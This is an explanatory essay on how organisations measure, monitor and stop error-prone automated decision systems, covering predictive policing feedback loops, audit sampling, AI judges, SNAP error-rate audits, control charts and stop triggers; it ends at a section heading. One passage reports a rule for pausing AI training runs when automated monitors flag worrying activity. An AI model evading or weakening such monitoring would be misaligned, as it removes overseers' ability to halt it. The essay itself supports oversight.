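Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. Police then add the crimes they find there to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show that such a feedback loop can preserve an early mistake indefinitely.

Imagine two districts, A and B, with equal crime. By chance or because of past patrols, the records contain 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Each day, one officer visits A with a probability equal to A's share of the records, and otherwise visits B. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and adds any crime they find to the records.

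There is a 60% chance that the next recorded crime will be in A, which would raise A's share to 61/101. There is a 40% chance that it will be in B, which would reduce A's share to 60/101. On average, A's share becomes

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6.

The expected share therefore stays at 60% however many crimes the officer records. In any one run, the share drifts a little and then settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, which has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A has only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than half of the patrols.

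If the officer chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin, the bias would fade. After 900 more recorded crimes, A's expected share would be 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. More data therefore corrects the initial error only if the records don't determine where the officer goes.

If crime is even slightly higher in one district, the model eventually sends every patrol there. Resident reports reduce this effect because people can report crimes no matter where the officer is. The table shows three cases calculated with the formulas of Ensign and colleagues. The last column gives equal weight to crimes found by patrols and crimes reported by residents, and assumes residents report crime in proportion to how much there is.

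| Chance of finding a crime on a visit to A / B | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols, using patrol finds only | With resident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 50% | 40% on average, from the 60/40 start | 50% |
| 10% / 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10% / 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

The 100% figures can be misleading because the model may take an extremely long time to reach them. Suppose A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40. If B has twice as much crime as A, a rough calculation suggests that B would receive 90% of patrols only after the two districts had recorded about 8,000 crimes in total. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, it would take more than 100 trillion. When two districts have similar crime rates, the practical danger is that the original imbalance will persist.

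Feedback should be strongest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug crimes, and weaker for burglaries, which victims usually report. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial system, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. The software repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. This was also a simulation, so it doesn't show how much any real police force distorted its records.

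Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require knowing the true crime rate. Police would record a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's current share of the records, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. In the example, the chance that the officer visits A and then records a crime found there is 0.6 × 0.4, and for B it is 0.4 × 0.6. These are equal, so the initial imbalance gradually disappears. The remedy depends on officers being equally good at finding crime in both districts, which may not be true in practice.

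### Predictions that change the outcome

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that affect the outcome being predicted. For example, if a bank charges someone a higher interest rate because it predicts they will default, the extra cost makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. Repeated retraining then means choosing

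θ(next) = the settings with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(now)).

The process may settle on a model that retraining no longer changes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they proved that the process will reach one if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions. But a stable model is only the best fit to the data it helped to produce. Another model might have led to better outcomes, and the bank's records would not show this.

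In medicine, a correct prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it and prevented the outcome. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 300 of those cases. The records now show that only 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so 90% of the flags look wrong, although only 60% of the patients would have been fine without treatment. A hospital that trusted the records might switch off a model that had helped 300 people.

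A system's measured error rate can also fall while its decisions get worse. If a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors withdraw their treatment, more of those patients will die and the model will look more accurate.

### Is decline inevitable?

Some systems hardly decline. Vela and colleagues found models of hospital waiting times and weather whose errors stayed nearly constant for several years, even though the underlying data shifted. Occasionally a model's error fell for a while as it aged. A system that applies a few written rules to reliable records may run for years without getting worse, as long as the law doesn't change.

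Sudden breaks can do much more harm than slow decline. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and its error rate rises steadily from 5% to 7% over the year, it makes about 1,000 extra mistakes. If the rate jumps from 5% to 45% the day after an annual audit, it makes 40,000 extra mistakes before the next one. HMRC's removal of the employment check and the Australian amendment were both sudden breaks. Organisations can look for such breaks with control charts, which the next section explains, but they should also test a system whenever someone changes the software, the procedure or the law.

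Regular retraining, the usual remedy for an ageing model, can make the model worse if its predictions have influenced the new data. In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They assumed that doctors acted on a model's predictions and saved some of the patients it flagged, then retrained the model on the resulting records. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, its ability to leave low-risk patients unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%. The retrained model associated the characteristics of patients whom doctors had saved with low risk.

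The size of that fall depends on how often the simulated doctors followed the model and how well their treatment worked. The study still gives hospitals a good reason to record which patients they treated because of a prediction, and to account for this before retraining.

### If nobody measured the starting error

Showing that a system has got worse requires an earlier error rate to compare with the current one. An agency that has kept its old files can sometimes estimate the earlier rate by re-examining a random sample of decisions from the system's first year, using the facts and law of that time. It can then compare the result with a recent sample. A lender can't do this for the applicants it refused, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

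An agency that has no error counts can still look for reasons to expect a system to get worse. It can check whether the law has changed, whether different people now apply, whether a supplier has updated the software, and whether the system's decisions affect its training data. These checks won't provide an error rate, but people can find some faults without one. For example, a lawyer could have discovered Australia's unlawful cancellations by comparing one clause of the 2022 act with the steps in the software.

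An unmeasured system may have been inaccurate from the start, so a lack of change is reassuring only if the original error rate was acceptable. Faults built in at the start harmed most of the victims in the three Australian software incidents. Even if the error rate stays constant, the total number of victims grows each year. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year with a 5% error rate makes 5,000 mistakes in its first year and 25,000 in five years.

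## How can the error rate of a running system be measured?

An agency can measure a system's error rate with a random-sample audit, in which reviewers carefully re-examine decisions drawn at random. The agency needs its own case files, skilled reviewers, and a written definition of a wrong decision.

### Defining an error

The agency should define an error before anyone sees results, because a bad result gives officials a reason to narrow the definition. In Michigan, an auditor who asked only whether claimants had received too much money would have counted as correct most of the fraud findings that the state later reversed. In Australia, an auditor who asked only whether people deserved to lose their payments might have counted up to a third of the cancellations as correct, although all of them were unlawful.

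Reviewers also need to know whether to judge a decision by the facts available at the time or by the actual facts. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid in the United States, uses a household's actual circumstances in the month under review. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* objects that a state can incur an error even when a caseworker decided correctly and the household's circumstances changed afterwards. SNAP's definition works well for measuring how much money was paid incorrectly, but it tests the people or software that made the decision less fairly. Reviewers can record both judgments for each case.

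Small changes in how an error is defined can change the measured rate. SNAP reviewers ignore payment errors below a set amount, and in 2012 officials raised that amount from $25 to $50, which did not make any payments more accurate. In a 2015 audit, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General listed this change among the policies that had helped lower the reported error rate.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

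The invented fraud check from earlier screens 100,000 claims. It flags 6,500 of them, 4,900 wrongly, and misses 400 ineligible claimants among the 93,500 it doesn't flag. The agency doesn't know either error count and can review at most 770 cases.

If it draws all 770 from the full list, only about 50 will be flagged cases, too few to estimate the wrong-flag share to within ten percentage points. If it draws 385 from each group, it can estimate that share to within about four. It then has to weight each group's result by the group's size:

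overall error rate = 0.065 × 75.4% + 0.935 × 0.43% = 5.3%.

An unweighted average of the two results would be 38%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 770 cases drawn from the full list. Even so, the 385 unflagged cases would probably include only one or two missed frauds. Estimating the missed share to within 0.2 points would take about 4,100 unflagged cases.

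Someone who doesn't run the system should use random numbers to draw the sample from a complete list of decisions. Michigan's misleading 93% error rate came from a batch of cases that was not chosen at random.

Reviewers must also account for every case in the sample. Suppose they settle 345 of 385 cases, find 60 errors among them, and can't settle the other 40. The error rate among settled cases is 17%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 16% to 26%, depending on how many of the 40 are errors. The agency should report that range.

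### Reviewing without seeing the system's answer

Reviewers who can see the system's decision tend to agree with it, as the radiologists did with the false AI ratings. The agency should therefore remove the decision from the file and mix flagged with unflagged cases, so that reviewers can't guess the decision from how the cases are grouped.

Reviewers also need information that the system lacked. SNAP reviewers interview households again and have more time and information for each case than the caseworkers who made the original decision. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) report in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that each review takes about nine hours.

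Some cases are worth giving to two reviewers who work independently. If they disagree about 15% of the cases, the agency should probably clarify its definition of an error before it publishes an error rate of 10%.

### Sample size and the margin of error

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would produce a range containing the true rate. An agency that has no idea what to expect can use *p* = 50%, which requires the largest sample.

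| Expected error rate | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 5% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The margin-of-error formula becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors. For example, a sample of 73 cases at a 5% error rate would contain about four. Statisticians use exact methods for such samples.

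A sample with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding no errors in 385 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year would make nearly 800 mistakes a year.

### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

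In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that sometimes give the wrong result. It works equally well for reviewers. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly fault 5% of sound ones. If *e* is the true error rate, the rate they report will be

observed rate = 0.90*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*).

Rearranging this gives

*e* = (observed rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

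An observed rate of 20% therefore implies a true rate of 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. The same algebra recovers an error rate from the share of recommendations that staff overrule.

The agency can estimate the 90% and the 5% by giving reviewers some cases that a more careful panel has already settled. Dividing by 0.85 increases the margin of error, from 4.0 to 4.7 points with 385 cases. Uncertainty in the two estimates increases it further.

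The divisor, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the reviewers tell wrong decisions from sound ones. As *J* approaches zero, the corrected estimate becomes unstable. Epidemiologists have known since 2003 that the correction can make an estimate less accurate than the raw figure, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured error rate most when the system is accurate. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, the same reviewers will report an error rate of nearly 6%, and about 85% of the errors they report will be correct decisions that they misjudged. An agency auditing an accurate system should therefore have a second reviewer check every apparent error.

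### Deciding a few cases without the system

Careful review can't reveal whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, so the lender described earlier could say only that its error rate was between 3.5% and 33.5%. Suppose it had lent to a random 200 of the 3,000 applicants it refused, and 150 had repaid. It could then estimate that 75% of refused applicants would repay, give or take six points, and that about 26% of the software's decisions were wrong, give or take two points. To get these estimates, the lender would have to absorb the losses on the 50 loans that defaulted.

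The ethical objection is that the lender expects some of these loans to harm the borrowers, who may end up with debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record. In other settings, strangers bear the risk. For example, if a court releases defendants at random, one of them could attack someone. The people affected usually haven't agreed to take part.

The main reply is that nobody has tested the system's judgement that these people are bad risks. If that judgement is wrong, the lender will go on wrongly refusing thousands of people. This argument is strong in the case of small loans, where the applicant wants the money and the lender can absorb the loss. It is much weaker for releasing people whom a court considers dangerous, and it would hardly ever justify refusing medical care at random to patients the system would approve.

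A lender can reduce the harm by approving more of the applicants just below its cut-off and very few of the worst risks, then weighting the results to correct for the different approval rates, though it will learn less about the worst risks. A court can sometimes avoid experimenting. If it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened to similar people whom strict judges detained.

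Randomly choosing which staff can use a system tests whether it improves decisions at all, rather than how often it makes errors. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave some employment caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, which counting errors in its recommendations would not have revealed.

### Combining many machine reviews with a few human ones

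An AI model can review every decision for a small fraction of what people would cost, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of human reviews to correct the model's total:

estimate = *h* + λ(*M* − *m*).

Here *h* is the error rate people find in the sample, *m* is the rate the model finds in the same sample, and *M* is the rate it finds in all decisions. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets.

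Suppose a model marks 12% of 100,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 400, it marks 13% as wrong and people mark 9%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 9 + (12 − 13) = 8%. On average this method gives the right answer even if the model is badly biased, because it corrects for the bias measured in the sample.

The precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. The table shows this example's margin of error in percentage points, first for a model that disagrees with people in about 6% of cases and then for one that disagrees in about 12%.

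| Method | 6% disagreement | 12% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human reviews alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| With the model, λ = 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| With the model, best λ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With the better model and the best λ, 400 human reviews give an estimate about as precise as 800 reviews would without the model. With the worse model, setting λ to 1 makes the estimate less precise than using the human reviews alone.

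The agency has to estimate the best λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this can make the estimate of the error rate worse if the sample is very small or the model is poor. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the model's answers and the human ones exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.05 for a sample of 400 and 0.24 for a sample of 20. They also found that using the same cases to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small.

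### How good are AI judges?

Most research on AI reviewers concerns models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked when an AI judge with a Rogan–Gladen correction would give a more precise result than direct review with the same human effort. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and direct human review was more precise than all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini beat direct review.

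Under the formula, an AI judge must be very accurate to be useful for checking an accurate system. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the judge has to be right about 96% of the time, on both correct and incorrect decisions, before this method beats direct review. Newer models may well reach that level on routine cases with complete files. Prediction-powered inference can work with a less accurate judge because it can give a poor judge's verdicts little weight.

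The Rogan–Gladen correction can greatly reduce the amount of human review an agency needs. Lee and colleagues show that an agency can keep using an old set of human reviews after the system's error rate has changed, as long as the judge still catches the same share of errors and wrongly faults the same share of sound decisions. Prediction-powered inference generally needs a new human sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 human-labelled pairs of items from scientific peer reviews to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the model was equally reliable across all of them.

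That assumption failed when Fiedler used AI judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's *J* was 0.38 for the first model's answers but only 0.09 for the second's, so it could barely distinguish the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. When he reused one set of human reviews for both models, the corrected result in one case favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An agency that reuses reviews to compare its software before and after an update could similarly conclude that a harmful update was an improvement. It should have people review a fresh sample from each version.

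An AI judge may also make the same mistakes as the system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some cases are harder than others, so if one program fails on a case, another is more likely to fail on it too. The overlap is probably greater if the judge and the system use the same underlying model or see only the same incomplete file.

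### Estimates without any human review

Some methods try to estimate a system's current error rate using only old cases with known answers and new cases without them. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the kinds of old cases that have become more common. In the earlier example of a fraud check that is wrong more often about self-employed people, it would correctly predict that the overall error rate rises from 4.2% to 6.6% as their share of cases grows.

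Other methods estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Saurabh Garg and colleagues use the old cases to choose a confidence threshold, then take the share of new cases above it as the estimated accuracy. Models are often overconfident, so in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues adjust the model's confidence separately for each type of answer, which helps when one type is rare.

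Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of change. For example, the amendment to Australia's benefits law made the automatic cancellations unlawful without changing the software's inputs or outputs, so an error rate calculated only from those would have been the same before and after.

Every label-free method must therefore assume that something has stayed the same. Importance weighting assumes that the right answer for a given kind of case has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this assumption is common among such methods, and that researchers have mostly studied them in settings where they know the source of the change. The estimates take little enough effort to run every day, and an agency can use them to decide when to order a human audit, but they can't replace one.

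### Turning an audit into an alarm

An agency can detect changes sooner by reviewing a small random sample every week and plotting the results on a control chart. Suppose an audit has put the error rate at 5% and reviewers check 200 cases a week. Chance alone will make the weekly figure vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points.

The alarm level is usually set three standard deviations above the baseline. Here that level is 9.6%, or 20 errors in a week. If the error rate stays at the baseline, a false alarm will occur about once every seven years.

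If the true rate doubles to 10%, there is a 53% chance of an alarm each week. The agency would notice after about two weeks on average, and within four weeks 95% of the time. If the rate jumped to 45%, as in the earlier example, the agency would almost certainly notice within the first week, after fewer than 800 extra mistakes instead of 40,000.

The chart is much slower to reveal small changes. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% would take about 14 weeks to trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart would halve that time without causing more false alarms. Each week, the agency subtracts 11.5 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which is set to zero if it would fall below zero. The agency investigates when the total passes 15.

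At two hours a case, reviewing 200 cases a week would occupy about ten people. With 50 cases a week, the agency would need only two or three people but would take about eight weeks to notice a doubling of the error rate. An agency should choose between these sample sizes by comparing the cost of reviewers with the harm the system could do in the six extra weeks.

The chart's alarm level could be too high or too low because the baseline error rate is an estimate. If an audit of 385 cases finds a 5% error rate, the margin of error is about two points. The chart also can't show a fault until reviewers have settled the affected cases, so if they need three months to settle a case, the agency will learn of a sudden fault three months late.

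### How the United States measures errors in food aid

SNAP has done this kind of measurement for decades. State agencies use caseworkers and software to decide who gets help and how much, and the audits measure the decisions regardless of who or what made them. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, Congress set up the audit system in 1977 to diagnose problems and guide improvements, not to punish states.

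Every state reviews a random sample of the households it pays SNAP benefits. In the 2023 fiscal year, they reviewed 45,467 cases out of 22.2 million households. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the cost of these reviews at about $100 million a year, roughly 0.1% of what SNAP pays out.

Federal reviewers then re-examine about a third of the states' sample. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance* sets out how to combine the two:

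*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*).

Here *y* is the average error that federal reviewers find in their smaller sample, *x* is the average the state found in those same cases, *X* is the average the state found in its full sample, and *b* is estimated from how closely the two sets of findings agree. Prediction-powered inference uses the same formula, with an AI model in place of the state reviewers. Survey statisticians developed the formula decades before anyone applied it to AI.

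The national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). This is the share of money, not households, affected by errors. It includes both overpayments and underpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional, so it is not a fraud rate.

States also review a separate sample of people whose benefits they refused or stopped, according to USDA's annual quality control report. SNAP therefore measures both kinds of mistake, which few of the systems described earlier do. But the 10.62% does not include wrongful refusals.

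### Penalties and the temptation to cheat

The federal government currently pays the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, a state's share from October 2027 will depend on its payment error rate. States with rates below 6% will pay nothing. The share rises to 5% of benefits at an error rate of 6%, 10% at 8%, and 15% at 10% or more. Missouri, whose rate was 8.7%, could owe $150 million a year, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026).

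Some penalty is defensible, because a state that spends only federal money has less reason to prevent mistakes, but the samples are too small for these thresholds. Federal reviewers examined between 155 and 428 cases per state in 2023. The typical 95% range was about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the two middle bands are only two points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if California's 2023 sample were drawn again, the state would have about an even chance of owing nothing or owing more than $2 billion.

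An older penalty, which still applies, accounts for this uncertainty much better. A state is liable only if, for two years in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. The penalties are also smaller. A state that pays out $1.5 billion a year with a 12% error rate would owe $9 million under the older rule and $225 million under the new one.

Oddly, the new law also delays payment for states with error rates of about 13.3% or more, so for a time a state at 13.5% will pay nothing while a state at 12% pays the maximum.

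States cheated even when much less money was at stake, back when SNAP paid bonuses to states with low or improving error rates. The USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states and found that all eight had used consultants or special committees to play down errors that their own reviewers had found. SNAP officials objected that the auditors had looked at only 140 cases. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random, and later events supported the auditors.

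The Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* describes a settlement in which Virginia admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. When reviewers objected, a manager pressured them into complying. Virginia received bonuses for three years in a row.

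A state can substantially lower its measured error rate by dropping a few cases. Suppose it reviews 1,000 cases with equal benefits and 100 of the payments are entirely wrong. If it drops 50 of those 100, its error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. The regulations raise a state's rate for unfinished cases, but here they would add only about 0.1 points. Under the new law, the state would pay nothing when it should have paid 15% of its benefits. Federal auditors should be able to recover some of the difference by estimating the errors in incomplete cases, provided they don't assume that those cases resemble the rest.

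A state can also lower its payment error rate without cheating, by refusing doubtful applications. Refusing an eligible family does not raise that rate, and the new law imposes no cost on states for wrongful refusals, which are measured separately. An agency that ties money to an error rate should therefore count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, and should not let the people it might penalise choose which cases stay in the sample. The Inspector General recommended considering a single review by federal staff or a third party.

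The reported national rate was 3.2% in 2013, when states were manipulating their reviews. It is hard to know how much of the rise since then comes from worse decisions and how much from more honest counting.

### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Sampling can't rule out very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 random cases and find no such mistakes. At two hours per case, that would take one person more than 300 years. An agency can improve its chances of finding these mistakes by sampling more heavily where the harm would be greatest, such as decisions to remove a child from a family, but only if it knows which decisions those are.

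Engineers faced the same problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where software with about 100,000 lines of code shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that such complex software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure.

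The station also has a second, much simpler shutdown system that uses no software. Littlewood and Rushby show that the chance of both systems failing in an emergency is at most the chance that the software fails multiplied by the chance that the simple system contains any design fault. If the simple system has a 1% chance of containing such a fault, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000. The argument depends on keeping the backup simple enough for people to check thoroughly.

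Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that nobody can calculate the probability of an undiscovered kind of failure. In 1995, three of the 57 control rods at a Texas reactor stopped just short of full depth during a shutdown. The rods had passed their tests, but the fuel assemblies had begun to buckle in a way the operators had not foreseen. The reactor stayed safe because its designers had allowed for more error than they expected.

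This is a strong objection to using last year's error rate as a guarantee for next year, though it doesn't undermine audits of past decisions. Wortman and Kee recommend safety margins and several layers of protection. HMRC now gives a month's notice before stopping Child Benefit, which is such a margin because it protects most eligible families even from faults nobody at HMRC has thought of.

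## What does it take to be able to correct or stop a system?

Weekly sampling can reveal within about two weeks that a system's error rate has doubled, but the extra mistakes continue until somebody intervenes. To intervene properly, an organisation needs a named person with authority to stop the system, a trigger set in advance, a fallback with trained staff, records good enough to find the people already harmed, and money to compensate them.

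### Who can give the order

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that correcting an AI system takes both technical safeguards and an institution with the authority to compel changes. Often, different people control the safeguards and hold the authority. An engineer may know how to switch the software off but need permission from a director who has not heard about the fault. Naming one official, with a deputy and direct contact with the engineers, removes much of the delay this causes.

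Authority can also be split between organisations. Many American courts use risk scores such as COMPAS when sentencing. Rost rates the means of correcting these tools as "adequate", because they are simple statistical models and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn them. But no authority oversees every jurisdiction that uses them, so a state that finds a fault in one can stop only its own courts from relying on it.

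A named official may still have reasons not to act. Someone whose budget depends on the savings from a fraud check will be reluctant to switch it off, and anyone who stops a system that turns out to be sound may take the blame. An organisation can reduce the fear of blame by deciding beforehand what evidence justifies a stop.

### A trigger fixed in advance

Without a preset trigger, officials have to decide whether the evidence is bad enough while it is still coming in, and they usually have a reason to wait another week. HMRC opened a record number of Child Benefit enquiries after it knew it had to act. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab research group, describes much longer delays in stopping Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, which ran for years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that had made the harm plain.

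A usable trigger combines a measurement, a deadline and an action. For example, an agency could set a rule that if it finds 20 errors in a weekly sample of 200, it will halt all new payment suspensions that day. Some triggers need no error rate, such as a judge's finding of a mechanical fault, a change in the governing law or a surge in calls.

The trigger should also specify what staff do when they are unsure. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that staff must pause a training run when in doubt. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Australia's employment department, by contrast, kept cancelling payments for nearly ten months after lawyers first raised doubts.

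### How wrong is too wrong?

An agency needs some way to choose the error rate at which it will stop. Suppose that each right action brings a benefit *B* and each wrong one does harm *H*, measured in the same units. If *w* is the share of actions that are wrong, which for a fraud check is the wrong-flag share, the average net benefit of an action is

(1 − *w*)*B* − *wH* = *B* − *w*(*B* + *H*).

This is positive only while

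*w* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the agency should stop once more than 25% of its actions are wrong. At exactly 25%, the benefit of three right actions cancels the harm of one wrong one.

| Harm of a wrong action, compared with the benefit of a right one | Stop when the share of wrong actions exceeds |
|---|---|
| One third | 75% |
| Equal | 50% |
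| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Whether the Child Benefit rollout did more good than harm depends on the values of *B* and *H*. If all of the £60 million that HMRC says it saved came from the rollout's 9,300 ineligible families, each correct suspension saved about £6,500. Because 14,400 eligible families were also suspended, the scheme did more good than harm if a wrong suspension cost the family less than about £4,200 on average. Most families lost some weeks of a modest payment, so the scheme may have done more good than harm even though 61% of its suspensions were wrong.

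But passing the test shows only that a scheme is better than doing nothing. A letter with a month's notice would probably have saved nearly as much and harmed far fewer families. If the best alternative brings an average net benefit of *v* per case, the agency should continue only while

*w* < (*B* − *v*)/(*B* + *H*).

With *H* = 3*B* and an alternative worth 0.4*B*, the limit falls from 25% to 15%.

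An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. HMRC could have stopped suspensions in Northern Ireland alone, where 90% were wrong, and left the rest of the scheme running. Where a system produces scores, raising the cut-off may prevent most of the harmful actions and keep the useful ones.

The rule can't make an unlawful decision acceptable. Robodebt's averaging would have been unlawful whatever result the rule gave. Choosing *H* is a value judgement, and the agency making it usually receives the benefit while someone else suffers the harm. An official who leaves out *H* will calculate a limit of 100% and so never stop the system.

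### If nobody knows the error rate

Officials can rarely tell from appeal figures whether *w* is above or below 25%. For example, between 9% and 98% of Medicare Advantage denials may have been wrong in 2024, and that range contains every limit in the table above except the last.

A small sample is often enough, because the official only needs to know which side of the limit the system is on. If reviewers check 50 random flags and find 25 wrong, the true share is probably between 36% and 64%, well above the 25% limit. Telling 27% from 25% takes a much larger sample, but a wrong choice matters least when the share is that close to the limit. With *H* = 3*B*, continuing at 27% loses only 0.08*B* per action.

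The agency still has to decide what to do while it counts the errors. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a week, *H* = 3*B*, and the count will take eight weeks. The system is either good, with 10% of its actions wrong, or bad, with 60% wrong. The table shows the total benefit or harm over the eight weeks, compared with taking no action.

| Default | Actions taken | If 10% are wrong | If 60% are wrong |
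|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 8,000 | +4,800*B* | −11,200*B* |
| Cap at 50 a week | 400 | +240*B* | −560*B* |
| Suspend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the system running makes sense only if the official thinks there is less than a 30% chance that it is bad. An official with no evidence has little basis for that confidence.

Suspension avoids further harm but produces no new cases, so the agency has to rely on its old files. A cap on the number of cases limits the harm to a twentieth of its uncapped level and still produces 400 cases in eight weeks. If the agency chooses those cases at random and follows each to its end, it can estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. HMRC capped its restarted scheme at 50 cases a week, though it could have done so before the original rollout.

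The best default also depends on what happens to people when the system is off. Suspending a fraud check leaves claimants with their income, but suspending the software that approves new claims may leave applicants with nothing. For an unmeasured system that takes something away from people, a cap and a deadline for counting its errors seems the best starting point. Suspension is better if there is evidence of a specific fault or if the harm can't be undone. A system that grants something should usually keep running while people review its refusals. Letting a system run while no one is counting its errors is the hardest default to defend, because the official still won't know the error rate a year later.

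### What a wrong stop costs

In the example, suspending a good system for eight weeks gives up benefits worth 4,800*B*. Such losses are easy to overlook, because a patient whose deterioration the software would have predicted doesn't know that a warning is missing. The people who take over the cases also make mistakes, perhaps more than the software did if they are rushed or out of practice.

Staff also learn to take the trigger less seriously after repeated false alarms. A three-standard-deviation control chart gives a false alarm about once in seven years, which is tolerable for one system, but an agency with 50 such charts would get about seven a year. It might therefore respond to an alarm first with a cap and an urgent second sample, and suspend the system only if that sample confirms the fault.

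### Running without the software

A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year handles about 2,000 cases a week. Suppose the remaining staff can decide 500 a week by hand. A six-week halt would leave 9,000 cases waiting, and the same staff would need another 18 weeks if they had to clear them after the software restarted. Someone whose application arrived in the last week of the halt could wait more than four months.

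Agencies therefore have to plan the fallback before they dismiss the people who used to do the work. Hiring replacements takes months, and new staff may not be able to do what the old staff did. HMRC dropped its employment check partly because it thought the check was too difficult for temporary staff.

An agency can keep the skill by having staff always decide a random 5% of cases without the software. In this example that is 100 cases a week, which would also give the agency a current comparison between its staff and its system. During a halt, staff can decide urgent cases first while a simple rule covers the others, such as continuing each person's existing payments until someone has reviewed the case. Some people will be overpaid under that rule and may later have to return the money.

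Redden and colleagues report that Michigan's legislature eventually passed a law, in 2017, requiring people to carry out fraud detection again. This change did not guarantee accuracy, since the state's investigators had already made many wrong findings of their own.

### Contracts, money already spent and dependent systems

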